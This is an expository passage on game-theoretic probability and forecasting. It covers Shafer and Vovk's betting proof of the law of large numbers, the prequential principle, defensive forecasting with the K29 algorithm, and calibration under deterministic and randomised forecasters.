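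Other strategies need no fixed N or ε. For a coin priced at 1/2, Ville's bettor multiplies his starting money by 2^n r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)! after r heads in n tosses. This factor is about 427 after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and 0.12 after 50 heads in 100. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, split Skeptic's money among infinitely many accounts. Each account has its own fixed betting direction and fixed fraction of its current balance that Skeptic bets every round. Either the average error tends to zero, or Skeptic's capital grows without limit.

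### Where the inputs went

Neither the strategy nor the proof uses the input x_n, so Reality may choose it in any way, even after seeing Skeptic's past bets. The theorem holds for every sequence of inputs, forecasts and outcomes.

The betting theorem holds even for the peeking selector of the previous section. The average error there was about 0.25 over 10,000 rounds, so Skeptic multiplies his money by about 2,500. Bounding the error under a conditional law required assuming that the selector doesn't leak information. The betting theorem doesn't need this assumption because it guarantees only that either the average error is small or Skeptic gets rich, and he gets rich when the selector leaks information.

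Because the theorem is so general, it gives no reason by itself to expect small errors. Anyone who expects them must also believe that Skeptic won't get rich by betting against these particular forecasts. Shafer and Vovk call this belief the fundamental interpretative hypothesis and keep it separate from the mathematics. It would be false for the peeking selector.

Skeptic can also test the forecasts on low-pressure evenings alone, by applying the same strategy to the first 300 of them and betting nothing on any other evening. If the average error on those 300 evenings reaches 0.2, he has 4 × 300 × 0.04 = 48 times his money, even if errors on other evenings cancel out these errors in the overall average.

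In a 2012 paper listed in the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, Kumon, Li, Takemura and Takeuchi built a betting strategy from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from several inputs. The strategy performed well against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts.

Skeptic has to place each bet before he sees the outcome. A critic who searches an old record can almost always find a strategy that would have won, so finding one is not evidence against the forecasts. Vovk argues that anyone who offers forecasts as statements about the world should agree in advance on how others may test them.

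### The same law with a probability space

The standard version of this theorem, which Kolmogorov proved in 1929, begins with a probability space, which consists of all possible sequences and a probability measure P on them. The forecast p_n must be the conditional probability under P that y_n = 1, given the past and x_n. The total error S_N is then a martingale with variance at most N/4, as in the previous section. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average error reaches ε with probability at most 1/(4Nε²), which is again 1/40 in the example.

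Under any joint distribution P that yields these forecasts, Skeptic's capital is a martingale that never goes negative, so he multiplies it by 40 with probability at most 1/40. One betting strategy therefore proves the theorem with the same bound for every such P, whatever P implies about the inputs. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) makes this point about betting proofs in general.

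*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) shows that, for finite probability spaces, betting allows every test that a probability space would. If a running score starts at 1, never goes negative, depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, and is a martingale under every possible distribution, then it is the capital of some betting strategy.

Over 30 days, the betting game requires Forecaster to supply only the 30 forecasts she announces. The joint distribution P must also specify the forecasts she would have made if the weather had turned out differently. Thirty days of rain or no rain have 2^30 possible histories, so P contains more than a billion separate numbers, even without the inputs.

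### The prequential principle

The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a similar view of testing in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called it the prequential approach, a name that joins "predictive" and "sequential". A statistician uses a method to make a series of one-step forecasts and judges the method by how well the forecasts do. Under the prequential principle, this judgement should depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on any strategy or joint distribution behind the forecasts.

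Dawid and Vovk give an example of what goes wrong otherwise, in which two forecasters predict a number each day. They make the same forecast for the first day. From the second day on, both use a normal distribution with variance 1, but one expects half of the previous day's value and the other always expects 2. The actual value is 4 every day, so their forecasts are always identical.

Suppose a statistician picks a later day and calculates the probability, as of the start, that the value on that day would be 4 or more. This probability is 0.00027 under the persistence forecaster's joint distribution and 0.023 under her rival's, more than eighty times as large. The statistician would condemn the persistence forecaster much more severely than her rival, though their records are the same. Skeptic can't treat them differently, because he bets at the prices they announce.

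Dawid and Vovk distinguish weaker and stronger forms of the principle. The weak form requires that the test statistic not depend on the strategy behind the forecasts. The strong form requires the same of the statistic's significance, at least in long sequences. A "super-strong" form extends this to forecasters who have additional information, such as the temperature when they forecast rain, so it covers inputs. The betting law of large numbers satisfies all of these forms because its factor of 4Nε² depends only on N and the average error.

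The prequential principle ignores the forecasts a method would have made in other circumstances, which users may care about. A method that forecast well in a dry summer gets a top score even if it would have failed badly in a wet one. The forecasts it would have made in another town matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use it there. The principle is a sound rule for judging a record, but it doesn't show how far the record generalises.

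### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesians would reply that Forecaster has probabilities for the inputs whether she announces them or not. On Bruno de Finetti's account, a person's probabilities are the prices at which she would buy or sell bets. She is coherent if her prices allow no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that makes her lose for certain. As Dawid describes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a coherent Bayesian therefore has a joint distribution over everything she could conceivably observe. This includes barometer readings, so leaving her probabilities for them out of the game only hides part of what she believes.

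The objection is strongest for forecasts more than one day ahead. Suppose that on Monday evening Forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of rain on Wednesday. She knows that on Tuesday evening she will say 70 per cent if the pressure is low and 20 per cent if it is high. To be coherent, her 40 per cent must be the average of those two figures, weighted by the probabilities of low and high pressure. The weights must be 0.4 and 0.6, so she has implicitly given low pressure a 40 per cent chance. If she said 90 per cent on Monday instead, a gambler who knew her plan could sell her a ticket for 0.90 and buy it back on Tuesday for at most 0.70.

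A forecaster who looks only one day ahead avoids this. She sets a price for Wednesday's rain only after she has seen Tuesday's pressure, so her forecasts imply nothing about the pressure.

In a 1982 comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane points out that requiring a joint distribution would force Forecaster to anticipate every future event that might affect her forecasts, including new meteorological theories, and say in advance how each would change them. He considers this beyond human ability, though he defends coherence as an ideal.

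Dawid's own argument is more damaging, because it applies even to someone who could do all this. He proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before her next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose she gives a median for each day's maximum temperature. Under her joint distribution, whether the temperature exceeds the median each day is like the toss of a fair coin. Even if it has exceeded the median on 80 per cent of days for years, her distribution still gives the next day a chance of one half, and she can't correct for the pattern without becoming incoherent. Dawid concludes that she should distrust her distribution anyway, and revise or replace it as she would any failing statistical system. Evidence that she should do so must come from a test outside the distribution, such as Skeptic's.

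### Vovk's reply and what it leaves standing

In *The diachronic Bayesian* ("diachronic" means "over time"), Vovk accepts that Forecaster should have a joint distribution over future outcomes each morning, but denies that she must get it by conditioning the previous morning's distribution on yesterday's rain. Conditioning would be right if that rain were all she had learned. But a forecaster such as the UK Met Office also receives data from weather stations around the world and from space, and no realistic protocol could list it all. Shafer makes the same point in his lectures: "In practice, you always learn more than A."

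Suppose that each morning Forecaster announces a probability distribution over the outcomes of all the remaining days, up to some fixed last day, and gives every possible sequence a positive probability. Vovk's Proposition 2.4 shows that coherence over time then requires little of her announcements. However erratic they are, and whatever the outcomes, there is a finite probability space in which ordinary conditioning produces exactly those announcements and that history of announcements and outcomes has a positive probability.

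The proof adds hidden signals to account for changes in the forecasts. Suppose Forecaster puts the chance of rain on Sunday at 10 per cent, and raises it to 90 per cent the next morning. Imagine a signal that had a 10 per cent chance of arriving overnight. The chance of rain is 90 per cent if the signal arrives and about 1.1 per cent if it doesn't. The average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011, or about 10 per cent, which matches her first forecast. If the signal arrived, her second forecast is also right. Vovk adds a new signal in the same way for every later morning.

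Skeptic therefore has no strategy that profits from the forecaster's changes of mind without risking a loss. He would need to know her later forecasts when he placed his earlier bets. The gambler in the pressure example did know them, because the forecaster had settled her plan in advance, so Vovk's result doesn't protect a forecaster who commits to an incoherent plan and lets others see it.

Even without a joint distribution, each morning's forecasts must still be coherent. If Forecaster prices rain on Sunday at 30 per cent and no rain at 60 per cent, Skeptic can buy both tickets for 0.90 and collect 1 whether or not it rains.

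The forecaster also risks her reputation if she changes her mind freely. In the Sunday example, Skeptic could have bought tickets at 0.10 and sold them the next morning at 0.90, for nine times his money. He would have risked losing nearly all of it, since the price might have fallen instead, so this is not a Dutch book. But if her forecast for the same Sunday swings from 10 per cent to 90, back to 10 and up to 90, a Skeptic who bets on each swing multiplies his money by 9³ = 729 and so discredits her forecasts, even though they are coherent.

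A Bayesian can cite Proposition 2.4 in support of the objection, because it implies that every such forecaster behaves as if she were conditioning within some larger joint distribution. Vovk notes the link to a similar, older account of belief change. But the proof builds that distribution from the forecasts and outcomes after the fact, so Forecaster can't use it to make her forecasts. A tester doesn't need it to judge them either. The objection still holds as a description of an ideal reasoner, and it matters in practice to anyone who must set prices on the inputs themselves or decide tonight whether tomorrow's balloon reading will be worth its cost.

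Betting tests have a weakness when forecasts reach far ahead. Suppose that every morning for 1,000 days Forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of rain on the last day. If it rains, all 1,000 forecasts were too low by 0.6, yet Skeptic can have multiplied his money by at most 2.5, by buying tickets at 0.40 that pay 1 each. The forecasts all concern a single event, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one. Vovk proves a law of large numbers for decisions based on forecasts K days ahead, but its margin of error grows with the square root of K, and it is informative only when K is small compared with the number of rounds.

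## Forecasts that stay unbiased whatever inputs arrive

By the betting theorem of the previous section, either the average error is small or Skeptic gets rich. A forecaster who knows Skeptic's strategy can prevent him from getting rich. Before she speaks, she works out how he would bet against each forecast she might make, then picks one that he can't profit from. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced and named this method, which turns a strategy for testing forecasts into a strategy for making them.

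### A forecast that beats any continuous bet

The betting game needs one change. After Reality announces the input x_n, Skeptic states how many tickets he would buy at every possible price. His stake is now a function s_n(p) of the forecast p, and it must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes his stake jump. Forecaster then has a strategy that keeps his capital from ever growing:

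1. If s_n(p) = 0 at some price p, she announces that price. Skeptic buys nothing and gains nothing.
2. If s_n has no root, it has the same sign everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. If it is positive, she announces 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1, and his gain s_n(1)(y_n − 1) is zero or less.
3. If it is negative everywhere, she announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing, and his gain s_n(0)y_n is zero or less.

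The proof makes no assumption about x_n or y_n, but it does require the stakes to be continuous. If the stakes jump, Forecaster has to randomise. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised method from this one by smoothing the stakes until they are continuous.

In the squared-error strategy of the previous section, Skeptic's stake is proportional to 2S_{n−1} + 1 − 2p, where S_{n−1} is the total error so far, so the stake is zero when p = S_{n−1} + 1/2. Forecaster starts with 1/2. If it rains, the total error is 1/2 and she forecasts 1 for the next day. If it stays dry, the total error is −1/2 and she forecasts 0. From then on she repeats the last outcome, and her total error is always either 1/2 or −1/2.

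The forecaster's predictions satisfy the law of large numbers almost perfectly, but they are worthless. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, she predicts with certainty every day and is wrong about half the time. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, says that she performs her task too well. To get useful forecasts from the lemma, she needs a more demanding opponent.

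### Levin's neutral measure

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, had proved a similar lemma in 1976, which Vovk describes. A test of randomness assigns a score t(ω, P) to every record ω and every probability law P. The expected score under P is at most 1, so a high score is unlikely if P is true and therefore counts as evidence against P. Levin showed that if the test satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is a law P under which every record scores at most 1.

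For a single yes-or-no outcome and a continuous test, this is the binary lemma. Suppose the score is a(p) if it rains and b(p) if it doesn't, with p·a(p) + (1 − p)·b(p) ≤ 1 for every p. If a and b are equal at some p, neither exceeds 1 there, so that p can be the forecast. If a is always larger, the forecast p = 1 gives a(1) ≤ 1, and b(1) is smaller still. If b is always larger, p = 0 works similarly. For longer records, Vovk uses a minimax theorem instead of looking for a root of a − b.

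Levin's lemma also applies to a universal test, which is at least as strict as every other test of its kind, up to a constant factor. The resulting law is called neutral because every record counts as random with respect to it. Péter Gács later showed that no neutral law is computable under his definition of such tests. If the forecaster receives inputs, P would also have to be a joint distribution that includes them.

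The betting version avoids both problems by handling one round and one chosen test at a time. Akimichi Takemura noticed it in 2004, after a talk by Glenn Shafer at the University of Tokyo. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster published a similar observation the same year. In their paper on linear protocols, Vovk and colleagues extended the lemma to outcomes that can take more than two values.

### The K29 algorithm

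A more demanding Skeptic looks for errors that persist in similar circumstances. To describe the circumstances, Forecaster chooses a list of features Φ(p, x), numbers computed from the forecast and the input that vary continuously with p. In place of the single total error, she keeps one running total for each feature:

V_n = (y_1 − p_1)Φ(p_1, x_1) + … + (y_n − p_n)Φ(p_n, x_n).

The K29 algorithm, named after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the law of large numbers, works as follows in round n:

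1. Read x_n and form the summary function s_n(p) = Φ(p, x_n)·V_{n−1}, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up.
2. Announce a root of s_n. If there is none, announce 1 if s_n is positive and 0 if it is negative.
3. Read y_n and add (y_n − p_n)Φ(p_n, x_n) to the totals.

Written out, the summary function is the sum over past rounds i of

k((p, x_n), (p_i, x_i)) × (y_i − p_i),

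where the kernel k is the product Φ(p, x_n)·Φ(p_i, x_i). The kernel measures how similar two rounds are. If s_n(p) is positive, past forecasts were too low on the whole in rounds like this one, and Skeptic would buy at price p. At a root, the errors in similar rounds cancel out.

The guarantee follows by induction. Squaring the length of V_n gives

‖V_n‖² = ‖V_{n−1}‖² + 2(y_n − p_n)s_n(p_n) + (y_n − p_n)²‖Φ(p_n, x_n)‖².

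The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain, which the choice of p_n keeps at zero or below. If the feature list never has length greater than c, the last term is at most c². The squared length therefore grows by at most c² a round, and after N rounds

‖V_N‖ ≤ c√N.

Each feature's average error is thus at most c/√N in size, on every sequence of inputs and outcomes.

Forecaster can find a root with little computation by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. Perdomo and Recht note that the root need not be exact, since small errors in it leave the √N rate intact if they shrink fast enough over time. If the summary function is a straight line in p, as in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026), she can solve for the root directly.

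Vovk and colleagues tested K29 on artificial data without inputs, using a kernel that treated two forecasts as similar only if they were within a few hundredths of each other. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The running frequency fell only to about 25 per cent by the end of the zeros, because it gives old data as much weight as new. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly, and during the ones they rose again after lingering around 50 per cent.

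### Two examples by hand

In the first example, the features mark only whether the input is type A, say low pressure, or type B, high pressure. Φ is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The kernel is 1 for two rounds of the same type and 0 otherwise, so the summary function is the total error on earlier rounds of tonight's type, which doesn't depend on p. Forecaster says 1 if that total is positive and 0 if it is negative or zero.

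On the first evening of type A, the total error for A is 0, so she forecasts 0. If it rains, the total becomes 1 and she forecasts 1 on the next A evening. Another wet day leaves the total at 1, and a dry one returns it to 0. The total for each type therefore equals the last outcome for that type, and she forecasts that value next time. Suppose the inputs are A, B, A, A, B and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. She forecasts 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and finishes with a total error of 0 on A and 1 on B. The total for each type never exceeds 1, whatever order the types arrive in, whereas the general bound is 100 after 10,000 rounds.

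Perdomo and Recht give the same example without inputs. They start with a forecast of 0 and find that each later forecast copies the last outcome. But their stated rule forecasts 1 when there is a tie, so the pattern would fail after a dry first day. The total error stays within 1 whether the forecasts follow the stated rule or copy the last outcome.

This forecaster uses the current input to select which past errors to consult, and her calculation does not involve the input's probability. The induction holds for whatever x_n arrives, even if Reality sends 1,000 low-pressure evenings in a row or picks the type of evening by looking at her running totals. She could even publish her forecast for every possible input in advance and let Reality choose the input.

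The forecaster also copes with a selector who peeks and presents the penny only when it has landed heads. If her features mark which coin is the penny and which is the dime, she forecasts 0 for the first penny and 1 for every later one. She does this without learning how the selector works, by correcting for her positive error on the first penny.

The second example uses the features (1, p) and no input. The totals are now the sum of the errors and the sum of the errors multiplied by their forecasts. At the start every value of p is a root, and Forecaster picks 1/2. The outcomes are 1, 0, 1.

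| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Total error | Forecast-weighted total | Next summary function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 + p/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | −1/2 − 3p/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −3/4 | 1/2 − 3p/4 |

After round 1 the summary function is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so she forecasts 1. After round 2 it is negative for every such p, so she forecasts 0. After round 3 it has a root at p = 2/3, so she forecasts 2/3 in round 4. This is a compromise, because her forecasts have been too low overall, which calls for a higher one, but the high forecast she made was much too high.

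Keeping the forecast-weighted total small prevents her from copying the last outcome forever. If the outcomes alternate, a forecaster who copies them forecasts 1 before every dry day, so her forecast-weighted total falls by 1 every two rounds. After 10,000 rounds it would be about −5,000, while K29 with these features keeps it within √2 × 100, or about 141, of zero.

### Calibration and resolution

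Vovk later improved the algorithm slightly. His version, K29*, adds a term to the summary function:

s*_n(p) = s_n(p) + ½(1 − 2p)‖Φ(p, x_n)‖².

The extra term pulls forecasts towards 1/2. Splitting (y_n − p_n)² as in step 2 of the betting proof turns the formula for ‖V_n‖² into

‖V_n‖² = ‖V_{n−1}‖² + 2(y_n − p_n)s*_n(p_n) + p_n(1 − p_n)‖Φ(p_n, x_n)‖².

The middle term is again zero or less, and p_n(1 − p_n) is at most 1/4, so the bound on ‖V_N‖ falls from c√N to c√N/2.

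This bound covers many ways of weighting the errors at once. Suppose a weight function f(p, x) is a combination of the features with fixed coefficients, and write ‖f‖ for the length of the list of coefficients. Then K29* guarantees

|(y_1 − p_1)f(p_1, x_1) + … + (y_N − p_N)f(p_N, x_N)| ≤ ‖f‖c√N/2.

The same forecasts satisfy this for every such f, including one that a critic picks after seeing the whole record. The number of features can be infinite, because the algorithm needs only the kernel.

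Calibration follows from weights that depend only on the forecast. For example, a tent-shaped weight f can test the rounds in which Forecaster said about 30 per cent. It is 1 at a forecast of 30 per cent and falls in straight lines to 0 at 20 and 40 per cent. For a kernel that Vovk uses, ‖f‖² is the square of the average of f over the interval from 0 to 1, plus the average of its squared slope. For the tent this is 0.01 + 20, so ‖f‖ is about 4.5, and c is about 1.15. After 10,000 rounds, the weighted total error is at most 258.

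The limit of 258 is roughly twice what a forecaster who knew the true conditional law could achieve. For one weight fixed in advance, that forecaster would stay within 136 with 95 per cent probability. The limit of 258 holds with certainty, and for tents of this width around any forecast that leaves room for them. It is still loose for a weather station, because if the weights add up to 2,000, the average error near 30 per cent could be as large as 0.13. With a million rounds and the same proportions, that error would be at most 0.013.

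Calibration by itself is a weak requirement. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a forecaster who always gives 1 a probability of 50 per cent is calibrated, because half the outcomes are 1, even though the sequence is easy to predict. Her forecasts lack resolution, which is agreement between forecasts and frequencies among rounds with similar inputs. If the input shows whether the round is odd or even, her average error is 1/2 on odd rounds and −1/2 on even ones.

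Weights that depend only on the input make K29* correct such errors. The simple forecaster with two types shows how much using the input can help. If A marks the odd rounds and B the even ones, she predicts 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and is right every time after the first round. Without the marks, she copies the last outcome and is wrong in every round. The marks have to be in the input, because even an algorithm with good resolution can't separate rounds that look alike in its data.

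A forecaster can have both calibration and resolution and still make a systematic error. Suppose she says 40 or 60 per cent, equally often at low and at high pressure, and it rains with these frequencies:

| | She says 40% | She says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 60% | 40% |
| High pressure | 20% | 80% |

It rains on 40 per cent of the days when she forecasts 40 per cent, and on 60 per cent of the days when she forecasts 60. At both low and high pressure, her forecasts average 50 per cent and it rains on half the days. But for each combination of forecast and pressure in the table, her forecast is off by 20 points. Weighting the errors by a function of both the forecast and the input reveals this, and K29* bounds those weighted errors too. Vovk shows that if the inputs stay within a closed, bounded region, some algorithm drives the average weighted error to zero for every continuous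 weight function f(p, x) of the forecast p and input x.

How quickly that happens depends heavily on the number of readings. Suppose there are ten, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a critic checks the days on which all ten readings and the forecast fall under tents as wide as the one above. With the corresponding product kernel, ‖f‖ is 4.47 multiplied by itself eleven times, about 14 million, and the bound is uninformative until after more than 10^15 rounds. K29* needs no probability law for the inputs, but its guarantee at fine resolution in ten dimensions would take longer than a human lifetime to become useful. Coarser checks need far fewer rounds. A forecaster who wants only to avoid errors that rise or fall steadily with each reading can use the readings themselves as features, which keeps her constant small. She can also add several kernels and get all their guarantees at once,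 with a somewhat larger constant.

Forecasts made this way can match the observed frequencies better than the true probabilities do. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and always says 50 per cent will typically have a total error of about 50 after 10,000 tosses, and in the long run her total error will exceed any fixed multiple of √N, where N is the number of tosses. The total error of K29* always stays within a fixed multiple of √N. Vovk doesn't doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, so they must be better in some other respect, but he finds it unclear which. He calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm, after the law that describes how large the total error becomes when the forecasts are the true probabilities.

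When the only feature is a constant, squared loss provides an answer to the puzzle. Copying the last toss keeps the total error at 1/2, but its squared loss averages 0.5 a round, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. With richer features, K29* has to avoid such crude forecasts, and the puzzle is harder to dismiss.

### Reality's best reply

Vovk also shows that the K29* bound can't be improved in general. Reality has a strategy for choosing outcomes which ensures that, whatever the inputs and forecasts,

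‖V_N‖² ≥ p_1(1 − p_1)‖Φ(p_1, x_1)‖² + … + p_N(1 − p_N)‖Φ(p_N, x_N)‖².

K29* guarantees the same inequality in the other direction. Vovk's proof is geometric, but the formula for ‖V_n‖² under K29* also gives Reality's strategy. Reality makes it rain if s*_n(p_n) is at least zero and keeps it dry otherwise. The term 2(y_n − p_n)s*_n(p_n) is never negative, so the squared length grows by at least p_n(1 − p_n)‖Φ(p_n, x_n)‖² each round. If Forecaster uses K29* and Reality plays this strategy, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

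So for every N, some weight function f attains the bound on weighted errors. That function is built from the finished record, so the theorem doesn't show that Reality can produce a large error for a weight chosen in advance. It also doesn't show that errors of order √N are unavoidable, because the right-hand side is zero for a forecaster who predicts only 0 or 1. With a constant feature, K29* predicts only 0 or 1 after the first round.

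*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* shows that the √N growth of the K29 bound is the best possible for calibration with weights that vary smoothly with the forecast. Its adversary draws the outcomes at random and tracks the total error S. While S is below √N/3 in size, the adversary makes rain happen with probability 1/2 + λS, where λ = 3/(4√N). With N = 10,000 rounds, a total error of 20 raises the probability of rain to 65 per cent. To bring the total down on average, the forecaster has to forecast more than 65 per cent. This overstates the chance of rain and produces errors that go with high forecasts, which calibration forbids.

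### When the forecast changes the outcome

Since Reality may choose y_n after hearing p_n, the guarantees also hold when outcomes react to forecasts. Dawid showed that no forecaster can be calibrated in the strictest sense, using an adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Vovk and colleagues point out that, against this adversary, defensive forecasts with sufficiently narrow continuous weights approach 50 per cent, some from slightly above and some from slightly below. Anyone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places will find that it rains on about half the days with a forecast of about 50 per cent.

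People, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts that allow for their own effect exist, but didn't say how to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that K29 finds them efficiently.

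In his setting, a school might predict each pupil's chance of graduating from past records, and the prediction then affects how much help the pupil gets. The inputs come from a fixed law and don't react. The outcome depends on the input and the announced forecast in any way at all, and the forecaster doesn't know how. Perdomo's procedure has two steps:

1. Run K29 for n rounds, announcing each forecast and observing what happens. In every round the algorithm implicitly defines a complete rule from inputs to forecasts, and the forecaster keeps all n rules.
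2. For each new person, pick one of the n rules at random and announce its forecast.

K29's guarantee covers the first step because it holds for every sequence, including one that responds to the forecasts. A martingale argument then extends the guarantee to new people drawn from the same law. With ten weight functions that take values between −1 and 1, and a million rounds, every expected weighted error is below 0.013 with 95 per cent probability. Unlike earlier methods, Perdomo's doesn't require outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast. This matters because schools often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance falls below a fixed threshold, so outcomes can change abruptly at that threshold.

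Only the second step requires the inputs to follow a fixed probability law. Without one, nothing guarantees that the next person resembles the people in the first million rounds, though the forecasts in those rounds would be just as unbiased.

Perdomo then shows that such forecasts can be as bad as possible by another standard. His example has no inputs. If the forecaster announces p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is larger, so no single announcement is exactly right. But if she announces 0.5 half the time and a number just above it the other half, the opposite errors of 0.01 cancel out under any continuous weight, and her forecasts are calibrated as closely as she likes.

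Her squared loss is about 0.25, the same as for guessing at a fair coin, so the forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. No other way of forecasting would have given a noticeably higher loss. If she had always announced 0, the event would have happened 1 per cent of the time and her loss would have been 0.01. Always announcing 1 would have done equally well. The example shows that calibration gives her no reason to leave the worst equilibrium for a much better one. It doesn't show that calibration and accuracy conflict, because both constant forecasts miss perfect calibration by only one percentage point.

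Low loss is also not a sufficient goal when forecasts influence outcomes. If the event is a pupil dropping out, announcing 0 and announcing 1 can be equally accurate, but announcing 1 makes nearly every pupil drop out. Perdomo therefore argues that forecasters who influence outcomes must decide which outcomes they want.

Vovk had used an even simpler case in his 2006 lecture to show that ideal forecasts are not enough for such a forecaster. A decision maker chooses 0 or 1 each round, and Reality copies him. He loses 1 if both choose 0, nothing if both choose 1, and 2 if they differ. He believes that Reality always chooses 0, so he expects to lose 2 if he chooses 1, and he chooses 0 instead. Reality then chooses 0 every time. His forecasts are perfect, but he loses 1 in every round because he never tries choosing 1, which would bring no loss.

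## Exact calibration and interval coverage

K29 keeps errors small under weights that vary continuously with the forecast, so a forecast of 30.1 per cent counts almost fully in a check on 30 per cent. Some users of forecasts need a sharper check. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who unpacks his umbrella only if the forecast chance of rain is above 70 per cent. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, he can use the same rule everywhere. A traveller whose behaviour changed gradually around 70 per cent would need only the continuous kind of calibration. Foster and Hart also describe an online retailer that had learned to order more than its uncalibrated forecasts suggested. When it switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until its buyers adjusted.

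Exact calibration groups the days by their exact forecast. Over T days, let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is the sum of |m(p) − p·n(p)| over every distinct forecast p.

This measure is very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* describes a forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, and half the days are wet. Her calibration error is zero. If she adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, each day forms its own group and her error jumps to about T/2.

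### Why deterministic forecasts fail

The adversary from the first section makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so every forecast by a deterministic forecaster misses by at least 1/2. Days with the same forecast have the same outcome, so their errors can't cancel. The calibration error is therefore the sum of |y − p| over all T days, which is at least T/2. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior can guarantee that a Bayesian forecaster will be calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid gave a different proof the same year. The rain rule is now the standard example.

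Forecasting 50 per cent every day keeps the error over T days at or below T/2, and no deterministic method guarantees a smaller error. Grouping the forecasts more coarsely doesn't help either. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) uses only two groups, forecasts below 1/2 and the rest, and the average error is at least 1/2 in each group that occurs.

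The inputs don't help the forecaster, because the rule depends only on her forecast. A rival with a copy of her method may even find the sequence easy to predict.

The failure can also be very slight. The calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* cites a deterministic algorithm that keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds. Over a million rounds, changing the forecasts by about 0.002 on average would be enough, although the exact calibration error can be 500,000.

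### Drawing the forecast after the outcome is fixed

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration on any sequence. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation, so he must choose the outcome before she draws her forecast.

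Foster and Hart give a particularly simple method. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. In each round:

1. For each value, she computes her average past error, which is the frequency of rain on days with that forecast minus the forecast itself. A value she has never used counts as having no error.
2. If the average error is zero at some value, she announces that value.
3. Otherwise the error is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so there are two neighbouring values where it changes from positive to negative. She picks one of them at random, with probabilities that make the expected past error zero.

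Suppose it has rained on 40 per cent of the days when a forecaster said 30 per cent, and on 35 per cent of the days when she said 40 per cent. The errors, measured as observed frequency minus forecast, are +0.10 and −0.05. She now says 30 per cent with probability 1/3 and 40 per cent with probability 2/3, which makes the weighted average of the errors zero (1/3 × 0.10 − 2/3 × 0.05 = 0).

The proof bounds the sum of n(p)e(p)², where e(p) is the average error at p. If the forecaster announces c and the outcome is y, the sum changes by 2e(c)(y − c) − e(c)², plus remainders that add up to at most a multiple of m ln T. Let c̄ be the midpoint between her two candidate forecasts. Since y is the same whichever she draws, e(c)(y − c̄) averages zero. The distance from c to c̄ is only 1/(2m), so the expected change, ignoring the remainders, is at most the expected value of |e(c)|/m − e(c)², which can't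 exceed 1/(4m²). In the long run, the average of e(p)² over all rounds is therefore at most 1/(4m²), and the calibration error per round is at most 1/(2m).

With forecasts in steps of 10 points, this is 5 points. No method does better on that grid, because if the true chance of rain is 5 per cent every day, the nearest forecasts, 0 and 10 per cent, are both wrong by 5 points.

The proof requires the outcome to be fixed before the draw. If Reality saw the draw first in the example, it would make it rain after a forecast of 30 per cent and keep it dry after 40 per cent, increasing both existing errors. A randomising forecaster therefore can't publish her forecast before an opponent chooses the outcome, whereas K29's forecast can be published first.

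V'yugin shows that she must also keep refining her grid. If her possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, Reality can make the average error in one of his two groups reach about Δ/4 again and again. Vovk shows that for a yes-or-no outcome she never needs to randomise between more than two forecasts in a round, and these can be as close together as she likes.

### Rounding smooth forecasts

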